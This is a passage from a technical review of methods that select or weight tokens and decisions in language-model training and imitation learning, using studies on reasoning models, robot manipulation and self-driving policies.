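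|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.3 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.5 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 63.0 |

Preference training on whole responses used two to three million tokens. Training on uncertain cliffs used at most about 21,000 tokens and gave better results in all three models. A critical-token method, which weights the tokens within whole responses, did about as well as the best cliff training but used three to seven million.

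The comparison favors the cliff tokens in one respect, because the rollouts had already shown which alternatives worked, information that recordings of a demonstrator don't contain.

Ko and colleagues attribute the weak results for near-certain cliffs to the difficulty of changing a confident choice. Training on these cliffs lowered the probability of their tokens by at most 0.06 percentage points, compared with up to five points for uncertain ones. But if most near-certain cliffs are chance results, training had no error to correct in most of them. The two smaller models still gained about two points from training on near-certain cliffs, so part of the benefit of cliff training probably has another source.

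The amount of data also mattered. When the researchers used the same number of tokens for every type, the differences on GSM8K shrank to about a point, and the near-certain cliffs gave the best result for Llama-3.2-1B. On the 2025 AIME, the two Llama models solved under 1% of problems both before and after every version of the training.

### Tokens that stay hard to learn

In *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) start with high-loss tokens and ask whether they matter, whereas the previous experiments start with decisive tokens. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to each next token. Both were Qwen3 models, the student with 4 billion parameters and the teacher with 30 billion.

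The loss in this kind of training is the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher, which doesn't include the inherent unpredictability of text. Any remaining loss therefore means the student has failed to copy the teacher exactly. By contrast, much of the persistent loss that Lin and colleagues found in web text may be impossible to remove.

After the student stopped improving, Jiang and colleagues multiplied the average remaining loss on each token type by its frequency. They kept the types whose loss stayed high in similar contexts and called them Rock Tokens. The top 100 types made up about 18% of the tokens in a typical response and about 60% of the remaining loss. Most were mathematical delimiters, line breaks and other formatting, or words that open a new step, such as "So" and "Wait". The ten digits were also on the list. Most equally common words with more content, such as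 "triangle" and "equation", were not.

The score includes frequency, so these tokens aren't the ones the student predicted worst. Their median loss was 0.21 early in training and 0.19 later. The median for rare tokens with high loss fell from 2.02 to 0.85, although estimates for rare tokens are noisy. In this experiment the student improved on rare tokens and barely improved on common ones, the reverse of what we would expect from frequency alone. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimizer's rescaling of gradients may be responsible, but they have not tested this.

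One experiment tested whether Rock Tokens matter to the student's answers by banning 200 candidate types, one at a time, from its output. A type counted as important if banning it lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point and the change was statistically significant. Seven types (3.5%) met this standard on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, and three (1.5%) did on IFEval, a test of following instructions. No ban significantly improved accuracy. The size of the effect had almost no correlation with a type's entropy, frequency or remaining loss, with the largest correlation being 0.063 on MATH-500 and 0.071 on IFEval.

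These results are weaker than they look because, with 200 tests at the usual 5% level, about ten false alarms are likely on each benchmark. None of the ten tokens remains significant after correction for the number of tests. Jiang and colleagues point out that all ten changes were drops, which would happen by chance only about once in 500 times. This suggests that some of the bans did harm, but it doesn't show which ones. If most of the measured effects are noise, they would show no correlation with loss or entropy even if the true effects were correlated with them.

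All ten digits were on the list, yet none was among the seven types whose ban lowered accuracy in mathematics. This is odd, because a model that can't write the digit 1 would get many answers wrong. The bans may not have worked as intended.

Even a successful ban on a word differs from changing a single decision, because a model that can't write "So" can write "Therefore" and carry on with the same argument. If banning a word does no harm, the word is replaceable, but the choice between continuing and going back to check could still decide the outcome.

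Jiang and colleagues then repeated the training with the loss switched off for Rock Tokens and the short stretches of text around them. For comparison, they instead switched it off for random stretches with the same lengths and token frequencies. On 90 competition problems, normal training gave the best accuracy. Ignoring the Rock Tokens lowered accuracy somewhat, and ignoring random stretches lowered it much more. Their conclusion calls the drop in accuracy from ignoring Rock Tokens negligible, though they describe a clear gap from normal training when they report the experiment. The results suggest that a student learns something from these tokens, but less than from ordinary ones.

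The paper on Rock Tokens reports two different training speedups. One is 1.7 times, with Rock Tokens making up 18% of the output, and the other is 1.4 times, with 30% of tokens switched off. If every token takes equally long and a skipped token takes no time, skipping 18% can speed up training by a factor of at most 1.22, and skipping 30% by at most 1.43. The 1.4 figure is therefore possible, but the 1.7 figure is hard to explain.

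### How far hard and decisive tokens overlap

The lists from Wang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues share some words. Wang and colleagues treat a word like "Wait" as a fork that sets the direction of the reasoning, while Jiang and colleagues' bans suggest that a model can usually do without it. Both views could be consistent with Yang and colleagues' rollouts. Choices at uncertain points affect the outcome, but usually by a few percentage points at most. Changing one therefore rarely matters, though changing the model's behavior at all of them can.

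In Ko and colleagues' data, tokens other than the model's first choice made up 18% to 62% of cliff tokens, but only 3% to 5% of all tokens. Decisive tokens, as rollouts define them, are therefore much more likely than others to be improbable. But at most about one uncertain token in a hundred was decisive. Between 22% and 36% of all tokens were not near-certain, so even a 200-token response would contain at least 44 of them, while the average response contained 0.44 cliff tokens, some of them due to chance. A developer who gave extra weight to every high-loss token would reach many of the decisive ones, but most of the extra weight would go to harmless choices of wording.

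All of these rollout studies test models with at most eight billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Stronger models may depend less on single tokens. In the Qwen3 family, the share of responses that contained a cliff token but still ended correctly rose from 28% in the smallest model to 52% in the largest, and in the Llama family it rose from 23% to 35%. But these models could correct their reasoning before giving an answer, whereas an office assistant can't undo a 20,000-euro payment by correcting its reasoning after sending the money.

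The rollout studies also have no demonstrator, because the models wrote the text themselves. They can show where a model is uncertain and which of its choices affect the outcome, but not whether it copies people worst on the decisions that matter most. Testing that requires recordings of a demonstrator and a measure of how much each decision mattered, as in studies that compare a robot's action error at critical states with its error elsewhere.

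## Experiments that train on selected tokens

If tokens that hardly matter account for much of a model's loss, leaving them out of training might help the model learn the rest. But recordings of human behavior don't mark the stakes of each decision, so researchers have to select tokens using something a program can calculate. Most have used loss or entropy, often using a second model.

### Training against a reference model

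Rho-1, the best-known of these methods, starts with a small set of text that represents what the developer wants. For mathematics, Lin and colleagues gathered 0.5 billion tokens of high-quality text, some of it written by GPT models and some curated by hand, and trained a reference model on it. They then took another copy of the same starting model and trained it on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. For each token, the program calculated the excess loss, which is the current model's loss minus the reference model's:

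$$\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})}$$

Only the tokens with the highest excess loss in each batch counted toward the training loss. The researchers kept the top 60% for TinyLlama and the top 70% for Mistral, a larger model with 7 billion parameters. The other tokens stayed in the text as context. Excess loss is low for tokens that the current model has already learned and for tokens that neither it nor the reference model can predict.

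On nine mathematics tests, with a few worked examples in each prompt, TinyLlama averaged 38.1% accuracy with Rho-1 and 21.6% with ordinary training on the same pages, a gain of 16.5 points. Mistral gained 10.4 points, from 55.8% to 66.2%. When the researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the same 69,000 solutions, Rho-1's advantage shrank to 6.2 points for TinyLlama and 2.7 for Mistral.

Part of the gain comes from the reference data, which is chosen to represent the kind of mathematics the developer wants. Lin and colleagues also tried the method without curated data, training the reference model on the web pages themselves and using its loss and entropy to filter out noisy tokens. This raised TinyLlama's average on six of the tests by 1.5 to 3.3 points, compared with 22.6 points for the version with curated data. The difference suggests that most of the improvement depended on having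 good examples, although the two versions also score tokens differently.

### What excess loss selects

Suppose a batch contains just two tokens and the program keeps the one with the higher excess loss. One is "Kind" at the end of an email, and the other is "telephone" in the reply to a request for a new bank account. With invented probabilities, the scores are:

| Token | Model's probability | Reference model's probability | Model's loss (nats) | Excess loss (nats) |
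|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| telephone | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Selecting by loss alone would keep "Kind". Excess loss keeps "telephone", because the reference model has learned to predict it and the current model hasn't. But if the curated emails contained no fraud, the reference model might also give "telephone" a probability of 0.50. The excess loss of "telephone" would then be zero, and the program would keep "Kind". The program would also keep "Kind" if every curated email ended with "Kind regards" and the reference model gave "Kind" a probability of 0.95, because the excess loss of "Kind" would rise to 0.86. Stakes affect the selection only if the developer considered them when choosing the reference data.

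Excess loss also depends on which token occurred, so selecting tokens by it can change the distribution the model learns. Suppose the manager in the web text approves 80% of a certain kind of invoice and queries 20%, while the reference model, trained on more careful managers, gives each a probability of 50%. A current model that matches the first manager exactly has an excess loss of −0.47 on approvals and 0.92 on queries. If the program keeps only tokens with a positive excess loss, it trains only on queries until the model gives them a probability of 50%. Above 50%, it would train only on approvals. The model therefore ends up matching the reference model instead of the manager. Rho-1 sets its cutoff by ranking the tokens in each batch, so in practice the model might settle somewhere between 20% and 50% queries.

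This shift may be what the developer wants, but the model no longer matches the people who wrote the training text. Other selection methods raise the same two issues: whether the score reflects stakes, and whether it depends on the token that actually appeared or only on the context.

| Tokens the method keeps | Does the score depend on the token that came? | Do stakes affect the score? |
|---|---|---|
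| High loss | Yes | No |
| High entropy | No | No |
| High excess loss | Yes | Only through the choice of reference data |
| Strong disagreement with a teacher model | No | Only through the choice of teacher |
| Moderate loss relative to entropy | Yes | No |
| Those whose replacement spoils the answer | Yes | Yes, if the answer captures what matters |

### Selecting by loss or entropy

*ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) uses no reference model. It scores tokens by loss in one version and by entropy in the other. The method runs each text through the first layers of the network, discards the texts with the lowest average scores, and then trains on the highest-scoring tokens in the remaining texts. The researchers tried dropping between 5% and 20% at each stage.

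The experiments used GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of web pages, books, code and other text. At 350 million parameters, the method reached a target loss on new text with up to 22.5% fewer arithmetic operations than ordinary training. For the smallest model, average accuracy on nine tests was 39.4% with selection by loss, 39.0% with selection by entropy, and 38.5% with either ordinary training or Rho-1. These differences are small, and each figure is the best score seen during training. The method was also slower. The smallest model took 9.9 to 11.7 hours to reach a loss that ordinary training reached in 5.3 hours, because current chips process scattered, skipped tokens inefficiently.

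The target in these runs was ordinary log loss averaged over new text, so reaching it sooner is little evidence about high-stakes decisions. The two scores would still treat such decisions differently. In the earlier example, where the model gives paying a probability of 0.99 when it should telephone, selecting by entropy would probably drop the token, while selecting by loss would almost certainly keep it.

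However, selecting tokens by loss can distort the frequencies a model learns, because it favors unusual tokens. Suppose the training set consists of 100 invoices with the same context, of which the manager approves 80 and queries 20. A model that matches these frequencies exactly has a loss of 0.22 nats on each approval and 1.61 on each query. Dropping the 20 tokens with the lowest loss removes only approvals, leaving 60 approvals and 20 queries, so the ideal model now queries 25% of the invoices instead of 20%. Selecting by entropy does not change the proportions, because entropy is the same for all 100 invoices.

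Entropy acts as a context weight that can be zero. The earlier result, that the demonstrator's distribution remains the only optimum under context weights, assumed that every weight is positive. With a weight of zero, a perfect copy is still optimal, but so is a model that is confidently wrong in the contexts the program skips.

### High-entropy tokens in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in correct answers and lowers it for tokens in wrong ones. Wang and colleagues, who named the forking tokens, limited these updates to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. They compared this method with updating on all tokens, using Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

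*Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same 20% rule to smaller models from the older Qwen2.5 family. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The two studies used different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | Study | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Wang and colleagues | 66.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Wang and colleagues | 61.4 | 64.4 |
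| Qwen3-8B | Wang and colleagues | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lv and colleagues | 29.1 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Lv and colleagues | 18.5 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Lv and colleagues | 12.2 | 11.6 |

The rule clearly helped the two largest models and made little difference to the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that uncertain tokens let a model explore different lines of reasoning, and that small models lack the capacity to benefit. Their models also wrote longer answers when trained on uncertain tokens, 24% longer at 32 billion parameters. Answers became slightly shorter in the runs by Lv and colleagues. Longer reasoning may therefore account for some of the gain.

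Wang and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. Accuracy was much lower, and the model's overall entropy fell. They conclude that low-entropy tokens contribute little to learning to reason.

Low-entropy tokens could still be decisive, even if training on them changes the model very little. As with log loss, a token that the model already predicts with near certainty produces almost no update, however much depends on it. If the model almost never tries the alternative, training also provides almost no evidence about what the alternative would have achieved.

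Lv and colleagues proposed scoring each token by dividing its loss by the entropy at that position. They trained only on tokens that scored below 7 and above a lower limit, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.2 depending on the model. Accuracy was 2.1 to 3.3 points higher than with training on all tokens.

However, the lower limit had an erratic effect. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points with a limit of 0.2, 0.1 points with a limit of 0.1, and 1.1 points with a limit of 0.05. Chance differences between runs could explain this, particularly as the experiments used a single random seed. The upper limit could also exclude the choice that a confidently mistaken model needs to learn. If the model gives telephoning a probability of 0.01 and paying 0.99, the ratio for "telephone" is about 82, so the program would ignore that token even when the model telephoned and succeeded.

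### Tokens whose replacement spoils the answer

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* comes closest to selecting tokens by their consequences. The researchers had a model solve the training problems in GSM8K, always taking its most probable token, and kept the correct solutions. At each token, they substituted the model's second choice and let the model finish the solution from there, then did the same with its third choice. If both attempts gave a wrong answer, they counted the original token as critical. They then fine-tuned the model on the critical tokens alone.

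They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions and with training on an equal number of high-entropy tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent on eleven mathematics tests.

| Model | Critical share of tokens | All tokens | High-entropy tokens | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% | 49.3 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 52.8 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
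| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 61.1 | 60.7 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 38.7 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.6% | 39.7 | 39.3 | 42.3 |

Training on critical tokens beat ordinary fine-tuning for all five models, by 0.5 to 6.4 points. Training on high-entropy tokens did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for three of them.

The critical tokens were no harder to predict than the rest. Qwen2.5-7B gave them an average probability of 0.905, compared with 0.904 for other tokens, and its average entropy was 0.20 nats at critical tokens and 0.21 elsewhere. Critical tokens had lower entropy than the others in OLMo2-7B, and the difference was negligible in Llama-3.1-8B. Cliff tokens, by contrast, are often improbable, because rollouts can't detect high stakes at tokens that a model predicts confidently.

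More than 80% of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B were numbers, which makes sense because replacing a digit in the middle of a calculation usually ruins the answer. The researchers also tried training on all the numbers in the solutions, whether critical or not. For Qwen2.5-7B, this much simpler rule did better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than training on critical tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did much worse than both.

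These models were learning from their own correct solutions rather than another model's. A further experiment trained other models on solutions by Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-3B again did better with critical tokens than with all tokens. OLMo2-7B, from a different family, scored 4.7 points lower after training on all the tokens in Qwen's solutions than on all the tokens in its own. Training only on selected tokens from Qwen's solutions raised its score by 4.8 points, roughly making up the loss. For this model, the researchers selected tokens using a substitute measure, based on which tokens became more probable after critical-token training.

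In the main experiment, selection doesn't change the target distribution, because a model that always takes its most probable token makes only one choice in each context. If the demonstrator's choices varied, the method would favor those that led to correct answers, so the trained model would copy the demonstrator less and be optimized more for whatever the checking program measures. The method also requires trying the alternatives, which is easy in arithmetic but difficult when an alternative is to pay a fraudster.

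### Confident disagreement with a teacher

In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens where a model is confident and wrong. As in the Rock Token experiments, they used on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. They scored each position by the KL divergence from teacher to student, multiplied by a measure of the student's confidence. This divergence equals the average excess loss over tokens drawn from the teacher when the teacher is the reference model.

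The divergence compares whole distributions, so it doesn't depend on which token appeared, and a perfect copy of the teacher remains optimal. It can also distinguish positions where the student is confidently right from those where it is confidently wrong, which Xu and colleagues prove entropy can't do. But a developer can't calculate it for a human demonstrator, whose probabilities are unknown.

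The researchers tested three pairs of teacher and student models. The table gives the students' percent accuracy on MATH-500. The combined score in the last column is high when either the student's entropy or its disagreement with the teacher is high.

| Teacher and student | All tokens | Top 10% by entropy | Top 10%, confident and wrong | Top 50% by combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B to 4B | 76.7 | 70.8 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
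| Llama, 70B to 8B | 71.0 | 72.5 | 70.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B to 1.5B | 55.1 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 56.2 |

Xu and colleagues emphasize that training on a tenth of the tokens, chosen for confident error, nearly matched training on all of them, and this held for all three pairs. But choosing the same number of tokens by entropy worked at least as well in two of the three, so the evidence that confident errors are especially informative comes mainly from the first pair. Choosing tokens by the combined score beat training on all tokens in every case. It also beat entropy alone by 0.5 to 1.3 points when both methods kept half the tokens.

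They also tested travel planning, which is closer to work where a single decision can have serious consequences. The score was the share of a traveler's personal requirements, such as a budget or a diet, that a plan met. With a teacher of 14 billion parameters, a small student scored 11.7% after training on all tokens, 11.6% with the top fifth by entropy, and 12.6% with the top fifth by confident error. With a larger teacher, the corresponding scores were 12.8%, 12.7% and 13.6%.

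Xu and colleagues suggest that one confident mistake, such as booking a venue that is closed, can invalidate a whole plan. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how much depended on each selected token. In their experiments, only 3% to 15% of tokens were both confident and in clear disagreement with the teacher, so the selected fifth must also have included other tokens. Disagreement can also be about harmless wording, as it was for many of the Rock Tokens.

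### When ordinary fine-tuning does better

In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several selection methods on three newer models. They fine-tuned each model on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions, then tested it on the MATH benchmark and on four tests of general ability. The table gives accuracy on MATH, then average accuracy on the general-ability tests, both in percent and averaged over three random seeds.

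| Model | All tokens | Random tokens | Rho-1 | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.7 / 40.8 | 11.3 / 45.3 | 14.7 / 44.9 | 16.0 / 46.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.9 / 44.5 | 18.0 / 45.8 | 23.0 / 50.1 | 24.1 / 52.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.4 / 60.3 | 45.8 / 58.9 | 47.3 / 59.6 | 50.4 / 60.9 |

The study's overall score is the average of the two figures. Rho-1 scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on Llama (29.8 vs. 28.7) and Gemma (36.5 vs. 33.7), but lower on Qwen3.5-9B (53.5 vs. 54.9).

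On MATH alone, Rho-1 was never clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning. Its advantage on the smaller models was that they lost less of their general ability. On Llama, random selection preserved general ability just as well, so the benefit there may come from training on fewer tokens. Rho-1 still did better on MATH than random selection for all three models, so its choice of tokens was informative.

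These results are consistent with the large gains on web pages. Much of the text on web pages is irrelevant to mathematics, and discarding it lets the remaining tokens contribute more to each update. Worked solutions contain much less irrelevant text, so dropping tokens from them is more likely to remove something useful.

Wu and colleagues developed BRIDGE, which had the best overall score on every model. It estimates how much training on each token would lower the loss on a separate set of examples from the target task. It also shortens the prompts, keeping the parts that matter most for the selected tokens. Like Rho-1, it depends on examples that show what the developer wants. If those examples included enough fraudulent requests, BRIDGE might favor tokens that help the model handle fraud, but its measure of success is still the average loss on the examples.

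### What a model learns from skipped tokens

A model can learn from a token even when the token's own loss doesn't count, because the token is part of the context for predicting later tokens. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated a token's role as context from its role as a prediction target by replacing about 10% of the tokens in a training set with wrong ones. Some runs used the wrong tokens only as targets and others used them only as context, with the original text in the other role.

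Some replacements were random words, and others were plausible words that a small language model had chosen to fit the preceding text. A GPT-2 model trained on clean text had an average loss of 17.4 nats on the random words and 6.6 on the plausible ones. The random words reduced the trained model's accuracy on clean text more than the plausible words did when they were tokens to predict, but less when they were context. The same reversal appeared in SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and in further training of Qwen3 models.

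Yuan and colleagues then tried to repair the damage. They knew exactly which tokens were wrong, but removing the loss on plausible replacements did not help. Marking those positions as unreliable in the input reversed about 40% of the damage.

The selection methods above mostly score a token by how well a model predicts it, and they only remove its loss. Suppose a clerk approves a fraudulent request, and the rest of the email thread treats the payment as routine. If the loss on "approve" is dropped, the model isn't trained to write that word there, but it still learns to continue the thread as if nothing were wrong. To prevent that, a developer would have to flag the mistake or remove the emails that follow it.

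## Imitating robot operators, drivers and chess players

When a robot stacks cubes, researchers can measure how closely it copies the demonstrator at each step and, separately, how much each step matters to the outcome. Few studies of text have both measurements, because a recorded document doesn't show what would have happened after a different word. Ciftci and colleagues made both measurements on the same robot policies, defining a critical state by how much damage a small error can do there.

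### An adversary that makes small changes

Their method, SCRIM, starts with a trained imitation policy and leaves it fixed. A second network, the adversary, adds a small change to each of the robot's actions and learns which changes make the robot fail. In cube stacking, where each part of an action ranges from −1 to 1, the change could be at most 0.005. A third network, the critic, learns to predict the outcome on a scale where −1 means success and 0 means failure. The criticality of a state s is

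$$C(s)=\bar Q(s,a_E+\delta)-\bar Q(s,a_E)$$

where Q̄ is the critic's prediction, a_E the demonstrator's action and δ the adversary's change. If the critic predicts −0.9 for the demonstrator's action and −0.4 for the altered one, the score is 0.5. Ignoring a discount for later rewards, that means the chance of success falls from 90% to 40%. The critic learns while the adversary interferes throughout the task, so the score assumes that more interference will follow.

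In a simulated hammering task, the score peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the hammer's handle. A small error at that point can spoil the grasp. Once the gripper was lined up well, small errors in the grasp itself mattered less.

To check the scores, Ciftci and colleagues let the adversary act at only some of the steps. In cube stacking, disturbing the highest-scoring 5% of steps lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random 5%. In hammering, disturbing the highest-scoring 10% lowered it by 20 points, compared with 1 point for a random 10%. Random noise of the same size at the high-scoring steps lowered the success rate by at most 3 points in any of the four simulated tasks.

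The result for random noise matters because no adversary chooses an imitator's errors. Noise at every step of cube stacking lowered the success rate from 72% to 24%. If all steps were equally sensitive, noise at a twentieth of them would lower it by about 2.4 percentage points, but noise at the highest-scoring twentieth lowered it by only 1 point. These steps therefore don't seem unusually sensitive to random errors, though they are sensitive to errors in a particular direction, which a trained policy may or may not make.

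### Error at critical states

In cube stacking, the ordinary policy's errors tended to be larger at states with higher scores, but in peg insertion the policy was already accurate at critical states. These results are the most direct evidence on whether imitators copy consequential decisions worst, and the answer depends on the task.

Ciftci and colleagues then trained new policies that saw critical states more often. Their theoretical argument for doing so begins with the performance difference lemma, which adds up the value lost at each state the demonstrator visits. If the demonstrator's action is the best one nearby, the value lost grows with the square of the error, much as a walker loses height slowly when stepping away from the top of a rounded hill. An error half as large as the adversary's limit then costs about a quarter of the criticality score at most. Averaging over the demonstrator's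 states gives

$$J_E-J_\pi\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon^2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,C(s)\,\lVert\pi(s)-a_E\rVert^2\,\big]$$

where J_E and J_π are the values that the demonstrator and the policy achieve, γ is the discount and ε is the adversary's limit. The right-hand side is the ordinary squared error with each state weighted by its criticality. The argument assumes that value changes smoothly with the action. That is doubtful at the moment of contact, since a gripper either holds the cube or drops it.

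The table shows the percentage of 100 simulated attempts that succeeded. Every weighting method had the same overall sharpness, so they differed only in which states they emphasized.

| States that counted more | Cube stacking | Faucet turning | Peg insertion | Hammering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 | 48.5 |
| High SCRIM score | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 | 61.5 |
| Value varies widely across actions | 77 | 44.6 | 10 | 65 | 49.2 |
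| Best action far above average | 74 | 33 | 10 | 67 | 46.0 |
| Small movements | 41 | 21 | 5 | 69 | 34.0 |
| Close to the object | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The gains from SCRIM in cube stacking and hammering are too large to be chance differences between sets of 100 attempts, but the gain in faucet turning could be chance. The published figures also come from the best of several settings. With other limits on the adversary, cube stacking succeeded 73% to 83% of the time, still above 68%, and faucet turning succeeded 37% to 42% of the time.

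Weighting by distance to the object reduced average success to 2%, even though robots usually fail near the thing they are handling. Ciftci and colleagues blame the low weight it gives to critical states. A policy trained little on approaching the object may also never get close enough to use the rest of its training. Distance is a context weight, so an exact copy of the demonstrator would still have been optimal, but these policies must have been far from exact copies.

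On average, one of the two value-based measures did slightly better than no weighting and the other slightly worse, and both did much worse in peg insertion. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues proposed one of these measures in 2018, the gap in value between the best and average action. It counts harm from actions an imitator would hardly ever take and requires accurate values for all of them, whereas SCRIM needs good estimates only near the actions the policy already takes.

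A further experiment helps explain why weighting failed in peg insertion. When Ciftci and colleagues trained ordinary policies on a random quarter of the states, success fell from 26% to 14% in peg insertion but hardly changed or rose slightly in the other three tasks. Weighting therefore helped in the tasks where the policy had more data than it needed, but not in peg insertion, where it had too little. This fits Shimodaira's analysis of when weights help.

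Ciftci and colleagues also tested two tasks on a real robot arm, with 25 trials per policy. Weighting raised success from 56% to 76% in stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% in hanging a roll of tape on a hook. A difference as large as the one in stacking would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, and one as large as the one in hanging about one time in forty. The adversary needed 50 practice runs for stacking and 150 for hanging. With the same number of runs, a network that learned to correct the robot's actions by reinforcement learning reached 60% success in stacking and 4% in hanging. Ciftci and colleagues suggest that making a task fail is easier to learn than improving at it, because more actions lead to failure.

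None of these experiments tests plain log loss. The hammering policy outputs a single action, for which squared error is the usual penalty. The other simulated policies assign probabilities to clusters of similar actions, which is closer to log loss. The real robot ran π0.5, a model that generates movements by gradually removing noise. The argument about weights still applies to log loss because it concerns which states count in the average, but the gains may differ in size.

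### Weighting the moments when the robot meets resistance

Importance can also be measured without an adversary. *Beyond State-as-Action* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between where an operator told a robot to move and where it went. For example, when a plug meets its socket, the operator keeps pushing but the arm barely moves. The method gives extra weight to moments when the gap persists, when the robot later responds to it, or when the operator changes the command.

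Weighting raised success in cable insertion from 21 of 35 trials to 33, and in mating two connectors from 10 of 30 to 22, but in moving a package only from 24 of 30 to 25. It helped most where success depended on precise contact. It also improved alignment before insertion, from 27 of 35 trials to 33 for the cable, so the benefit extended beyond the moments of strongest resistance. Because the weights were never below one, they increased the overall size of the loss as well as changing its distribution, and Li and colleagues did not test the two effects separately.

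The choice of what to imitate mattered as much as the weights. When the policy learned the arm's measured positions instead of the operator's commands, it inserted the cable in only 9 of 35 trials. The measured positions don't show that the operator was still pushing.

### The copycat problem

Research on self-driving cars provides an especially clear example of a policy that has a low average error but makes a decisive mistake. A driver waiting at a red light repeats the same action for hundreds of video frames, then accelerates when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only once in that sequence, but when it drives by itself, it never starts moving. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) calls this the copycat problem.

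Suppose the driver's action changes in 1% of frames, and a copycat policy, which repeats the last action, is off by one unit in those frames and exactly right in the rest. Its average squared error is 0.01. A policy that responds to the road at the right time but is off by 0.15 units in every frame has an average squared error of 0.0225. If training can't find a more accurate policy that responds to the road, it will produce the copycat.

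Log loss creates the same incentive. With only two possible actions, a model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to repeating has an average loss of 0.056 nats. If the car sampled its actions from that model, it would eventually set off, but at a random moment unrelated to the light.

The problem explains the old puzzle of why giving a policy more information made it drive worse. A policy that sees several past images can infer its last action from them and repeat it. With only the latest image, it has to base its action on the road. Wen and colleagues found that, in a driving simulator with heavy traffic, the policy with past images had lower error on recorded driving but completed fewer test drives than the policy with only the latest image.

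To find the important frames, they trained a small network to predict each action from earlier actions alone. They labeled the frames where this network made large errors as keyframes and gave them more weight when training the driving policy. The table shows the percentage of test drives completed, with and without the car's speed in the policy's input.

| Policy | Speed given | Speed withheld |
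|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Several images | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Several images, keyframes weighted | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| Several images, rare actions weighted | 20.3 | 14.7 |
| Several images, policy's own errors weighted | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Weighting keyframes raised success by about ten points in both settings. When speed was provided, the weighted policy only matched one that did not use past images. When speed was withheld and the past images contained necessary information, the weighted policy was clearly the best.

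The last row is a reason to doubt that high loss identifies important decisions. It used boosting, a standard method that trains a series of policies and gives more weight to whatever the earlier ones got wrong. Keyframes also have high errors, but these come from a network that can't see the road, so they mark the places where seeing it is necessary. A policy's own errors are also high on frames that are noisy or impossible to predict.

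When the policies were given speed as an input, the keyframe policy was much more accurate than the ordinary one at keyframes and slightly less accurate elsewhere. Because keyframes are rare, its average error was slightly higher even though it drove better. When speed was withheld, the keyframe policy was more accurate everywhere, and its unweighted error on the training data was lower than that of the ordinary policy, which was trained to minimize that error. The weights had apparently led training to a better solution than the copycat, so the ordinary policy did not fail for lack of capacity.

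Keyframe weights depend on the action the driver took, so they are action weights and can change the ideal policy. That did little harm here, because a program generated the demonstrations and rarely acted at random. If a human driver sometimes braked for no reason, the weights would exaggerate that braking, which is why Wen and colleagues warn about noisy recordings. They also found that very large weights produced policies that sometimes failed to stay in their lane. Keyframes and high-stakes moments also aren't always the same. Holding the wheel steady beside a cliff is high-stakes, but it isn't a keyframe because the action doesn't change.

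### Prediction error and driving success

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) studied how well prediction error forecasts overall driving performance. They trained 45 models to steer a simulated car, saved copies at several points in training, and tested the copies in a town that was not in the training data. Among the half of the copies with the lowest squared error, the correlation between error and success was only 0.39 in absolute value. Leaving out the worse half probably lowers this figure, since correlations shrink when the range is narrow, but developers usually have to choose among fairly good models.

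Two of the models had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed was usually fine on straight roads, but then turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Such an error lasts only a moment, so it hardly affects the average.

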